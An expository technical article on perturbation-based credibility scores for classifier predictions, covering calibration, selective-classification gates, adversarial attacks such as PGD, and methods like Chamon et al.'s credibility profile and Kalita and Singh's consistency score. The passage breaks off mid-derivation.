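# Adversarial Attacks on Perturbation-Based Credibility Scores, and What Such Scores Can Guarantee

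## Perturbation-based credibility scores and how they are used

A perturbation-based credibility score is a number used to judge whether to trust a single prediction from a trained model. To compute it, one changes the input slightly, runs the model again and measures how much the output changes. A small change is treated as evidence that the prediction can be trusted. Engineers use such scores to decide which outputs a system may act on by itself and which a person should review, and to detect inputs that someone has tampered with.

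Suppose a neural network labels a chest X-ray "normal". The hospital's software adds faint random noise to the image and runs the network again. The label is still "normal" and its probability has hardly changed, so the software accepts the result and no radiologist checks it. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) proposed a check of this kind for chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and photographs of the retina. The check adds the noise eight times, takes the median change in the network's output, and flags the image as manipulated if that change exceeds twice the standard deviation of the changes on clean images. Averaged over three networks, three image collections and four kinds of attack, it flagged 94.8% of the manipulated images and 3.0% of the clean ones.

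Perturbation-based scores assume that some changes to an image should not alter the answer. For example, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) notes that a blood vessel is still a blood vessel when the image is upside down. Treating a stable label as correct also requires that wrong labels usually change under perturbation. Someone who can alter the image before it reaches the network has a strong incentive to make that premise false. They would look for a version of a diseased lung image that the network classifies as normal both before and after noise is added. A different attacker might leave a correct diagnosis unchanged but make it look unreliable, so that the software sends a radiologist a scan that did not need review. None of the four attacks in Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's test took the noise check into account, so their 94.8% figure applies only to attackers who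 tried neither strategy.

### Logits, softmax and overconfidence

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network does this by computing a raw score for every class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_J$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax probability of that class is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and the gap between the highest and second-highest logits is the logit margin. With two classes, the margin $\gamma$ determines the MSP, which equals $1/(1+e^{-\gamma})$. A margin of 2 gives an MSP of 0.88, and a margin of 4 gives 0.98.

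The MSP can be read as the chance that the prediction is right only if the model is calibrated, which means that predictions made at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Many networks are too confident. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. It got about 5% of the test images wrong, and its average MSP on those images was 80%. In the same paper, a network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this overconfidence partly to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small additions to a logit into large changes in probability. *h-calibration* (2025) lists other suspected causes, chiefly that networks overfit their training data.

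However, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer architectures (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs, meaning their predictions were right more often than their probabilities implied. This pattern did not carry over neatly to four collections of biomedical images, where convolutional networks, both old and new, had lower calibration error than the other networks. A hospital therefore cannot tell from the architecture alone whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident.

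### Models that the user cannot retrain

Many users cannot train a more reliable model, or train several and compare them. Retraining is expensive once a model is in service, and the buyer of a commercial radiology product usually cannot see its parameters or training data. Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, point out that such a buyer gets a probability for each scan, and sometimes only a yes or no. But the buyer can always submit the same scan again with small changes.

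Le and colleagues did this with CT scans, using their own frozen networks as stand-ins for a commercial product. They made 18 altered versions of each scan (six types of change, such as rotation, noise and motion blur, at three strengths) and learned how much weight to give each output. For pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.239 to 0.109. Their method still needs a set of labelled scans to learn the weights.

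In *Trust but Verify*, Chamon, Paternain and Ribeiro (2020) set a stricter requirement, that the score work on an already trained model and use no data beyond the input in question. They wanted this partly because privacy or security rules may make the training data unavailable, and partly because a score that relies on data can inherit the data's weaknesses. They use "credibility" for a measure based on how robust the model's output is to changes in the input. Their method needs the model's gradients, so a buyer who sees only outputs could not use it.

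### The gate

A gate is a rule that turns a score into a decision. It accepts a prediction if the score reaches a threshold and otherwise rejects it or passes it to a person. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes a classifier with a gate by its coverage, which is the share of inputs the gate accepts, and its accuracy on those inputs.

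In this example, three of five predictions are correct, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the other two are wrong, with scores of 0.7 and 0.5. The last column below gives the accuracy at the same coverage for a perfect score, which ranks every correct prediction above every wrong one.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy among accepted | Accuracy with perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40% | 100% | 100% |
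| 0.65 | 60% | 67% | 100% |
| 0.55 | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.45 | 100% | 60% | 60% |

If the classifier is right on a share $a$ of all inputs, a perfect ordering gives the best possible accuracy at coverage $c$, which is 1 when $c \le a$ and $a/c$ when $c > a$. For example, a classifier that is right 63% of the time can reach at most 79% accuracy behind a gate that accepts 80% of its inputs, whatever score the gate uses.

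AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sums up the ordering in one number without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The five predictions above make six such pairs, and the correct prediction scores higher in five of them (the exception pairs a correct prediction at 0.6 with a wrong one at 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. Below 0.5, wrong predictions tend to score higher than correct ones.

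The sets of predictions a gate can accept depend only on how the score orders them. Halving all five scores and the threshold leaves the accepted predictions unchanged. *COVER* (2026), a study of automated sleep staging, states the general point that a strictly increasing rescaling of a score does not change which sets of inputs can be accepted. Overconfidence and bad ranking are thus separate faults, and the usual remedies for overconfidence do little for a gate because they rarely change the order. The CIFAR-10 network that was 80% confident in its errors was even more confident in its correct predictions, so its MSP still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.93. A perturbation-based score has to improve on that ordering to justify its extra runs.

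### What an attacker may change and what they can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The altered input usually looks the same to a person. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), a clinician's reading of most altered X-rays stayed the same, while the classifier's output changed substantially.

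The perturbation budget defines how large a "slight" change can be. An L-infinity budget limits the change to any single pixel, so a budget of 2/255 lets each colour value change by up to two steps out of 255. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

Neither length predicts what a change will do, because the effect also depends on the direction of the change. An attacker's advantage comes from choosing that direction. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an attacker who changes every value by the full 2/255 produces an L2 change of about 3. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) rotated photographs of scenery by two degrees and measured an average L2 change of about 51 at the same image size. The rotation altered the predicted label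 in only 5.2% of cases.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to choose it. The gradient of the model's loss shows how to alter each pixel so as to make the error worse. PGD takes a small step that way, moves the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the true label $y$, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection back into the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. This makes a PGD test useful evidence of robustness but not proof, and they acknowledge that following the gradient could miss a much worse point.

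An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters and can compute these gradients directly. With black-box access, the attacker sees only outputs and has to estimate the gradients from many queries or build the attack on a substitute model and transfer it to the target, where it may fail. Transferred attacks can be much weaker than white-box ones. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against transferred ones.

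One altered input can be enough to harm a gate's performance. In the earlier example of five predictions, if an attacker raises the score of one wrong prediction from 0.5 to 0.95, the AUROC drops from 0.83 to 0.33. At a threshold of 0.65, the gate then accepts four predictions, two of them wrong. Its accuracy is 50%, lower than the 60% the user would get by accepting all five.

### Stability, correctness and tampering

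Users often want one score to settle whether the prediction is stable, whether it is correct, and whether someone has tampered with the input.

Stability describes how consistent a model's outputs are when its input changes, and it is meaningful only for a specified set of changes. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, distinguish the worst change within a set limit from the typical effect of random changes. They also show that the kind of change matters. A network that classified 91% of clean bowel-tissue images correctly was right on 77% when they varied the colour saturation and on 40% when they added motion blur. A score based on a few mild changes can therefore be high even when an untested change would cause errors.

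A guarantee about a stability score does not guarantee that the prediction is correct, because a model can keep the same wrong label when its input is perturbed. Kalita and Singh tested a network on 1,000 retinal scans, applying six mild changes to each. The network was right on 62.9% of the scans, yet on average it kept its label under 91.3% of the changes. (One of the six, a two-degree rotation, left these small images unchanged, so it could not affect the label. Over the other five, the figure is about 90%.) Even if labels had switched only on misclassified scans, those scans would still have kept their labels under about 77% of all the changes. These errors occurred without an attacker, so a proof that nobody could move the stability score would not have corrected any of them.

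Tampering means that the input was altered, whether or not the label is wrong. An untouched image can get a wrong label, and an attacked image can keep the right one if the attack fails. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska excluded both cases from their main test by using only images that the network had classified correctly and discarding failed attacks. Their detection rate therefore does not measure how well the check catches ordinary mistakes. For the 3.0% of clean images that the check flagged, the network's diagnosis was always correct but unstable.

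A score can do well on one of these and badly on another. Kalita and Singh's stability score was worse than the MSP at detecting errors on clean images but better at detecting images that PGD had altered. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* that methods for estimating confidence often fail when used to detect attacks. They propose a single score, computed from the network's internal activations, for detecting misclassified, unfamiliar and attacked inputs. They still have to test it on each task separately, and an AUROC means little unless the reader knows which two groups it compares.

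### The other meaning of "credibility"

Some papers use "credibility" as a technical term for a measure that does not require perturbing the input. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) find the training examples whose internal representations are closest to a new input's at each layer of the network (75 per layer in their experiments). For each candidate label, they count the neighbours with a different label. A high count means that the training data give the candidate little support.

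They then compare the count with the counts for a held-out calibration set of labelled examples. The candidate label's p-value is the share of calibration examples with a count at least as high. This follows conformal prediction, a family of methods that sets thresholds on held-out data. The label with the largest p-value becomes the prediction, and that p-value is its credibility. If 600 of 750 calibration examples have a count at least as high as the new input's, the credibility is 0.8. "Confidence" is defined here as one minus the second-largest p-value, so a prediction can have high confidence and low credibility when the training data support no label well.

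A low value in this sense means that the training data offer little support for the prediction, because the input is unfamiliar, ambiguous or manipulated. A low perturbation-based score instead means that small changes to the input changed the output. An unfamiliar image can be far from any decision boundary and keep its label under every small change, so the same prediction can have low credibility in the first sense and a high perturbation-based score.

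## How the scores are computed

Perturbation-based scores differ in which changes they make to the input and how they turn the model's responses into a number. The simplest scores apply the same mild changes to every input. Others use the model's gradients to find the changes that most affect the prediction. Chamon and colleagues compute their credibility profile by solving an optimisation problem for each input and taking the model's output at the solution.

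### Variance under mild changes

Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, studied networks that output a number for every pixel, such as the distance to whatever the pixel shows. These networks have no softmax and therefore no built-in confidence. The method transforms the image $X$ with a rotation or reflection $T$, runs the network $F$, undoes the transformation on the output and takes the variance over several choices of $T$:

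$$U(X) = \mathrm{Var}_T\left[T^{-1}(F(T(X)))\right]$$

Undoing the transformation lines the pixels up again, so each pixel gets one estimate per run. The method needs one run of the network for each transformation, but no gradients or labels. To enlarge photographs, Mi and colleagues used four rotations, each with and without a reflection, for a total of eight runs. For depth, they used only the original and its mirror image, because a depth network relies on the image being upright. Two variants perturb an intermediate layer, one by adding noise and the other by randomly switching off some of its units (dropout). Both need access to the network's internal activations.

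The argument for using variance starts from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its own mean. Let $Z$ be the output under a random transformation, $Y$ the true value and $C = |E[Z] - Y|$ the error of the average output. Then for any $t > C$,

$$P(|Z - Y| \ge t) \le \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{(t - C)^2}$$

$C$ can't be computed without the true value, so Mi and colleagues drop it and use the variance alone. This misses errors that stay nearly the same across runs. Suppose the true depth at a pixel is 5 metres and two runs give 2.9 and 3.1 metres. The variance is only 0.01, but the estimate is wrong by about 2 metres. The inequality still holds, but with $C = 2$ it bounds only the probability of errors larger than 2 metres. For example, the chance of an error of 2.5 metres or more is at most 4%.

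Mi and colleagues ask that the changes be "tolerable", meaning that they barely increase the network's error. That keeps $C$ close to the error the network makes anyway, which may itself be large. Whether variance tracks error therefore has to be measured, and the correlation varies a lot between networks. On Set14, a benchmark of 14 photographs, the correlation between an image's average variance and its average error was 0.93 for SRGAN, an enlargement network, and 0.36 for SRResNet, which does the same job but was trained with a different loss. Pixel-by-pixel correlations within images were weaker, at 0.39 for SRGAN and 0.27 for SRResNet.

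*Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) still defines input-perturbation uncertainty this way. With a classifier, one can also count how often the label stays the same or measure how the gaps between logits shift under random noise. Kalita and Singh combine label agreement with the change in confidence.

For classifiers, Mi and colleagues used the entropy of the softmax output instead of their variance score, because the softmax output already gives a measure of uncertainty without extra computation. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many classes. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, entropy had a correlation of 0.67 with the network's loss, compared with 0.54 for Monte Carlo dropout, which reruns the network eight times with random units switched off.

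### Changes aimed at the prediction

Random changes are an inefficient way to test a prediction, because most features of an image have almost no influence on the label. Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, concentrate the changes on the features that do. Their method starts from attributions, which divide the output among the input features. One way to compute them is to follow a straight path from a baseline input $b$, such as an all-black image, to the actual input $x$ and add up the gradients along the way:

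$$A_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the logit of the predicted class. With a baseline of zero, the ratio $A_j/x_j$ approximates how sensitive the logit is to feature $j$, provided the attribution is close to linear in that feature. The method resets features to their baseline values with probability

$$P_j = \frac{|A_j/x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k/x_k|}$$

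and reports the share of altered inputs that keep their original label. The cost is several gradient computations for the attributions plus one run for each altered input.

For example, suppose a model answers "yes" when $3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ exceeds 2, and the input is $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 2$. The attributions are 3 and 1, and dividing by the feature values gives sensitivities of 3 and 0.5. If each sample resets one feature, chosen with probability proportional to its sensitivity, it resets $x_1$ six times out of seven on average. Resetting $x_1$ changes the answer to "no", while resetting $x_2$ does not, so the confidence is 1/7, or about 0.14. If the two features were chosen equally often, the confidence would be 0.5. Because the confidence depends heavily on the sampling rule, it cannot be read as the probability of a correct answer.

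Jha and colleagues chose this rule because wrong answers often depend on a few features. In one example, a printed patch causes the network to classify a photograph of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, as a banana. After they masked the 0.2% of features with the highest attribution, many altered copies were classified as a yawl again. The same masking did not change the label of the unpatched photograph. In a test with a network for handwritten digits, 70% of digit images had a confidence above 0.85, compared with 19% of clothing images and 26% of letter images, neither of which the network could classify correctly.

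They also found low scores for most images altered by PGD and several other attacks, all of which targeted only the classifier. They acknowledge that small changes to an input can alter its attributions, so an attacker might be able to manipulate the score this way. They argue that fooling both a model and its confidence measure is harder than fooling the model alone. That is plausible, since the attacker has an extra condition to meet, but they did not measure how much harder it is.

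Instead of resetting features, one can move the whole input towards the decision boundary. Alarab and Prakoonwit (2022), in *Uncertainty estimation based adversarial attack in multi-class classification*, take the sign of the loss gradient, as a single step of PGD does, and move the input back and forth along that direction:

$$x_\epsilon = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x, \hat{y})$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class, so the method does not need the true label. The values of $\epsilon$ range from $-\epsilon_{\max}$ to $\epsilon_{\max}$. A test on Cora, a network of 2,708 academic publications, used ten outputs per input. The uncertainty is the entropy of the average output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs.

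This difference, known as mutual information, measures disagreement between the runs. If a two-class model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 in one run and 0.1 and 0.9 in another, the average is 0.5 for each class and the mutual information is 0.37. The mutual information is zero if every run gives each class a probability of 0.5, and also if every run gives the same class a probability of 1. A user who wants to catch ambiguous inputs as well as unstable ones therefore also needs the ordinary confidence.

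Alarab and Prakoonwit report AUROCs of 0.889 on Cora and 0.98 on handwritten digits for separating wrong predictions from right ones, in each case with their best network. They also point out that with more than two classes there are several decision boundaries, and moving away from the predicted class may not lead to the nearest one. Where this caused trouble, they recast the task as a set of two-class problems, each separating one class from all the others.

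### A learned change that should leave the output alone

Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, train a small additional network to produce the perturbation. It sits at an intermediate layer of the original network, whose parameters stay fixed, and replaces the layer's activations $m$ with altered activations $m'$. The rest of the original network, $G$, then computes an output from each. During training, the additional network has to make $m'$ as different from $m$ as it can while keeping the output the same:

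$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\,\|G(m_n) - G(m'_n)\|_1 - \beta\,\|m'_n - m_n\|_1\Big]$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much weight the size of the change gets. For a new input, the uncertainty is the amount by which the output changes after all:

$$U(x) = \|G(m) - G(m')\|_1$$

The additional network is meant to learn changes that are harmless for data like its training data. On an unfamiliar input, the learned change may be larger, or the output may be more sensitive to it, and either raises $U$. Xu and Fan call this epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge. They support the name by showing that a change to the input has the same effect on the network's first layer as a suitable change to that layer's weights. But this equivalence holds for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so it does not show that $U$ will be higher for unfamiliar ones.

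A separate branch of the additional network, trained at the same time, estimates the noise in the data. On photographs of skin lesions, the perturbation-based score separated wrong predictions from right ones with an AUROC of 0.855, compared with 0.829 for Monte Carlo dropout. On retinal photographs for glaucoma, its AUROC was 0.769, about the same as dropout (0.768) and well below the noise branch (0.870).

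With the additional network at an earlier layer, Xu and Fan removed the term that rewards large changes to the activations, and the AUROC on skin lesions fell only from 0.901 to 0.898. The term helped more with unfamiliar data, raising the AUROC for telling apart retinal photographs from two different collections from 0.839 to 0.877. The size of the output-preserving change therefore seems to matter more for detecting unfamiliar inputs than for detecting mistakes.

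CUPID shifts most of the computation from use to training. In Xu and Fan's classification test, training the additional network took about 80 minutes. CUPID then processed the test images in 10 seconds, compared with 50 seconds for Monte Carlo dropout. For enlarging photographs, they tried the rotation method of Mi and colleagues, which took twice as long per use but needed no training. On the Set5 benchmark, the rotation method's variance correlated with the error at 0.49, compared with 0.42 for the learned perturbation. CUPID also requires access to the network's internal layers, which the rotation method does not.

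### The credibility profile

Chamon and colleagues first give each class $k$ a credence, which is the negative of the model's loss if $k$ were the right answer: $c_k = -\ell_k(\phi(x))$, where $\phi(x)$ is the model's output. With the cross-entropy loss, which they use in all their experiments, the credence is $\log p_k$, the logarithm of the softmax probability. A credence of zero means complete confidence in the class.

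They consider these numbers unreliable at the original input $x_0$, because a small perturbation may change them a great deal. They therefore compute them at a different input $x^\star$, which balances "fit", the size of the losses, against "risk", the distance from $x_0$. The credibility profile is the list of credences $c^\star$ at an input $x^\star$ for which every other input $x'$, with credences $c'$, satisfies

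$$\|x^\star - x_0\|^2 - \|x' - x_0\|^2 \;\le\; \|c'\|^2_{W^{-1}} - \|c^\star\|^2_{W^{-1}}$$

Here $W$ is a diagonal matrix of positive weights $w_k$, and $\|c\|^2_{W^{-1}}$ stands for $\sum_k c_k^2/w_k$. In words, no other input can reduce the weighted squared losses by more than it adds to the squared distance.

Moving everything about $x^\star$ to one side turns the definition into an ordinary minimisation. The inequality says that $\|x^\star - x_0\|^2 + \|c^\star\|^2_{W^{-1}}$ is no larger than the same sum for any $x'$. Since $c_k^2 = \ell_k^2$, the input $x^\star$ is a minimiser of

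$$J(x) = \|x - x_0\|^2 + \sum_k \frac{\ell_k(\phi(x))^2}{w_k}$$

Large weights reduce the influence of the losses and keep $x^\star$ close to the original input. Chamon and colleagues tried weights of 100, 200 and 400, using the same weight for every class, and found that the perturbations shrank as the weight rose.

### Why a confident input moves towards uncertainty

Chamon and colleagues describe the perturbation as one that improves the fit to all classes simultaneously. Softmax probabilities cannot all rise at once, because they sum to one. The sum of squared losses is smallest when all classes are equally likely. For ten classes, it is about 53 at equal probabilities and about 416 when one class has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest equally. The nine large losses outweigh the small one, so minimising $J$ makes a confident prediction less certain.

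An example in one dimension shows the size of the effect. Let the input $x$ be a single number that is also the logit margin, so the losses for the two classes are $\log(1+e^{-x})$ and $\log(1+e^{x})$. The original input is $x_0 = 2$ and both weights are 1. Setting the derivative of $J$ to zero gives

$$(x - 2) + \frac{\log(1+e^{x})}{1+e^{-x}} - \frac{\log(1+e^{-x})}{1+e^{x}} = 0$$

The solution is $x^\star \approx 1.06$. The table compares it with staying at 2 and with moving to the decision boundary at 0.

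| Input | Probability of top class | Credences | Squared distance | Squared losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | (-0.13, -2.13) | 0.0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 1.06 | 0.74 | (-0.30, -1.36) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 0 | 0.50 | (-0.69, -0.69) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The profile changes from (-0.13, -2.13) to about (-0.30, -1.36). The predicted class stays the same but has lost some of its lead.

In this example, a larger starting margin always leads to a larger final margin. The profile therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the MSP, and a gate that used the final margin would do no better than one that used the MSP. The profile can add information only if the model is more sensitive at some inputs than at others. If the logit margin changed twice as fast with the input, a starting margin of 2 would fall to about 0.45 instead of 1.06, because a shorter move would be enough to reduce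 the losses. So if two predictions are equally confident, the one whose margin changes faster with the input gets the lower credibility.

### The constrained problem and its dual variables

The definition does not say how to find $x^\star$, and Chamon and colleagues derive their method from a related problem. Fix a list of target credences $c$ and ask how far the input must move to meet them:

$$r(c) = \min_x \|x - x_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \ell_k(\phi(x)) \le -c_k \ \text{ for every class } k$$

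Each constraint has a dual variable $\lambda_k \ge 0$, which acts as its price. If the problem is convex, $\lambda_k$ is the rate at which the squared distance grows as the target for class $k$ becomes stricter. At a solution, the dual variables satisfy

$$2(x - x_0) + \sum_k \lambda_k \nabla_x \ell_k(\phi(x)) = 0$$

Chamon and colleagues' central result is that the targets form a credibility profile when

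$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}W\lambda$$

The condition comes from minimising $J$. Setting the gradient of $J$ to zero gives the previous equation with $\lambda_k = 2\ell_k/w_k$, and replacing $\ell_k$ by $-c_k$ gives the condition. In the logistic example, the dual variables are about 0.59 and 2.72, and multiplying them by $-\tfrac12$ returns the profile (-0.30, -1.36). Chamon and colleagues call this condition counterfactual because it identifies the right targets without re-solving the constrained problem for many candidate lists. For a neural network, which is not convex, the result applies only to inputs near the solution.

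The same trade-off has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose $x_0$ is a corrupted version of an unknown clean input, and the clean input is normally distributed around $x_0$ with variance $1/(2t)$ in each coordinate. Each credence has a normal prior centred on zero with variance $w_k/(2t)$, and inputs whose losses exceed the targets receive an exponential penalty. The logarithm of a normal density is a negative squared distance plus a constant, so the two normal densities produce the squared terms of $J$. Chamon and colleagues show that, for large enough $t$, the profile is a local maximum of the joint probability density of inputs and credences. The weights then determine how surprising a strongly negative credence would be, and a user could set them from the relative frequency of the classes.

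This reading relies on assumptions about how the input may have been corrupted and which credences are plausible in advance. The calculation uses no observed error rate, so it does not turn the profile into a probability that the prediction is correct.

### The algorithm

The algorithm adjusts the input and the dual variables together. It starts at $x = x_0$ with every $\lambda_k = 1$ and repeats two updates with step sizes $\eta_x$ and $\eta_\lambda$:

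$$x \leftarrow x - \eta_x\Big[2(x - x_0) + \sum_k \lambda_k \nabla_x \ell_k(\phi(x))\Big]$$

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \Big[\lambda_k + \eta_\lambda\big(\ell_k(\phi(x)) - \tfrac{1}{2}w_k\lambda_k\big)\Big]_+$$

The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The input moves to reduce the losses, especially those with large dual variables, while the term $2(x - x_0)$ pulls it back towards the original. $\lambda_k$ stops changing when $\lambda_k = 2\ell_k/w_k$, which is the condition for a credibility profile.

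In the logistic example with both step sizes at 0.1, the first round moves the input from 2 to 1.92 and the dual variables from (1, 1) to about (0.96, 1.16). The dual variable of the less likely class rises because that class's loss is large, and this increase moves the input further towards that class in the next round.

Implementations should use the update of $\lambda_k$ from equation 13 of the paper, as above, because the paper's listing of Algorithm 1 has $\lambda_k$ in place of $\tfrac12 w_k\lambda_k$. The two expressions are equal only when $w_k = 2$. With the weight of 200 that Chamon and colleagues used in most of their experiments, the listing would solve a different problem.

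Each round takes one run of the network and one gradient computation, because the weighted losses can be added before taking the gradient. The total computation depends on the number of rounds, which Chamon and colleagues do not report. The algorithm is not guaranteed to converge for a neural network, although it never diverged in their experiments.

### The tests on CIFAR-10 and clothing images

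Chamon and colleagues computed profiles for two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 with 93% accuracy and a DenseNet169 with 94%, using a random sample of 1,000 test images. Despite the networks' similar accuracy, the ResNet's profiles differed considerably from its original outputs, whereas the DenseNet stayed confident on some images even after the perturbation. Chamon and colleagues take this as a sign that the DenseNet's decisions are stable, whether or not they are correct.

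They then used the ResNet's profile as a classifier, choosing the class with the highest credibility. It was less accurate on clean images than the network itself, but it let them trade coverage for accuracy more gradually. To do this, they used a gate that accepts a prediction only if the second-highest credibility is far enough below the highest.

For their main result, Chamon and colleagues attacked images with 100 steps of PGD, restarted ten times, at L-infinity budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. At 0.03, the softmax classifier got only one image right in half of the restarts, while the profile's accuracy stayed above 23%. Random guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%. Even at 0.01, a gate based on softmax had to reject more than 70% of the images to match the profile's accuracy on all of them.

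A second test used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of greyscale pictures of clothing, and followed the same pattern with budgets twice as large. The weakest attack cut the softmax classifier's accuracy by almost 60%. On clean images, the profile matched the unmodified network's 92% accuracy only after rejecting about a fifth of the inputs.

The pull towards uncertainty may explain part of the recovery. PGD tends to make the model very confident in the wrong class, which is where the squared losses are largest and the optimisation moves the input furthest. For a ten-class prediction at 0.99 and a weight of 200, the reduction in the losses can offset the penalty for moving the input by up to about 1.35 in L2 length. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 with PGD moves it by about 1.66. If both use the same pixel scale, the optimisation could undo much of the attack. Chamon and colleagues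 did not test this explanation.

The accuracy figures describe a new classifier that picks the class with the highest credibility, which can differ from the network's prediction. They do not measure how well the profile would separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones under attack. PGD also targeted only the network without the score, so the 23% applies to an attacker who ignores the score.

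## Testing a score on ordinary data first

A credibility score should pass a test on ordinary images before anyone attacks it. If the score ranks errors no better than the MSP and adds nothing when combined with it, the extra runs don't improve the user's decisions. The extra score also gives an adversary another target. For example, if a gate accepts a prediction only when both scores pass, an adversary who wants a correct prediction rejected needs to lower only one of them.

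Kalita and Singh made this comparison in 201 evaluations of image classifiers, each using 1,000 images. They repeated every combination of model and dataset with three random seeds.

### The consistency score

Their score uses six mild changes: a two-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint Gaussian noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. Let $\hat{y}$ and $c$ be the predicted label and the MSP for the original image, and $\hat{y}^{(k)}$ and $c^{(k)}$ the same quantities for altered version $k$, with $K = 6$. Label stability is the share of versions that keep the label, and confidence deviation is the average change in the MSP:

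$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}^{(k)} = \hat{y}\big], \qquad D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|c - c^{(k)}\big|$$

The consistency score gives them equal weight:

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - D)$$

Suppose the MSP is 0.90 for the original image and 0.88, 0.91, 0.86, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.60 for the six versions, and only the last version changes the label. Then $S$ is 0.83, $D$ is 0.07 and $C$ is 0.88. $D$ ignores which class has the highest probability, so a switch from one class at 0.90 to another at 0.90 adds nothing to it.

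### Results on clean images

The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from wrong predictions. "Frozen" networks keep the parameters they learned on ImageNet and get only a new output layer for the task.

| Models | Runs | MSP | Consistency score | Label stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
| Frozen vision transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.707 |
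| Networks trained fully on CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 | 0.781 |
| Thirteen frozen architectures on CIFAR-10 | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 | 0.704 |
| Ensembles of five output layers | 36 | 0.854 | 0.786 | 0.678 |

The consistency score did worse than the MSP in every group. For the frozen convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073). Computing it takes seven runs of the network instead of one, and in practice took about 8 to 15 times as long. Kalita and Singh tried three other definitions of confidence deviation, and the best raised the AUROC for these networks from 0.819 to 0.833. Changing the relative weight of the score's two parts made almost no difference.

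A gate accepts mostly confident predictions, so errors among those matter most. Among predictions with an MSP of at least 0.90 (about 600 images per run, 15 of them misclassified), label stability had an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to chance. The consistency score reached 0.692 and the logit margin 0.773. Adding label stability and confidence deviation to a statistical model that already used the MSP and the margin lowered its AUROC by 0.001.

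### When a label can flip

Part of the explanation is an inequality that holds for any classifier and any change to the input. Let $z$ be the logits for the original image, $\gamma$ the logit margin and $\Delta$ the displacement, meaning the list of changes in the logits. If the label flips from $\hat{y}$ to another class $j$, then $j$ must have caught up:

$$z_j + \Delta_j \ge z_{\hat{y}} + \Delta_{\hat{y}}$$

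Before the change, $\hat{y}$ led $j$ by at least $\gamma$. So

$$\gamma \le z_{\hat{y}} - z_j \le \Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat{y}} \le |\Delta_j| + |\Delta_{\hat{y}}| \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

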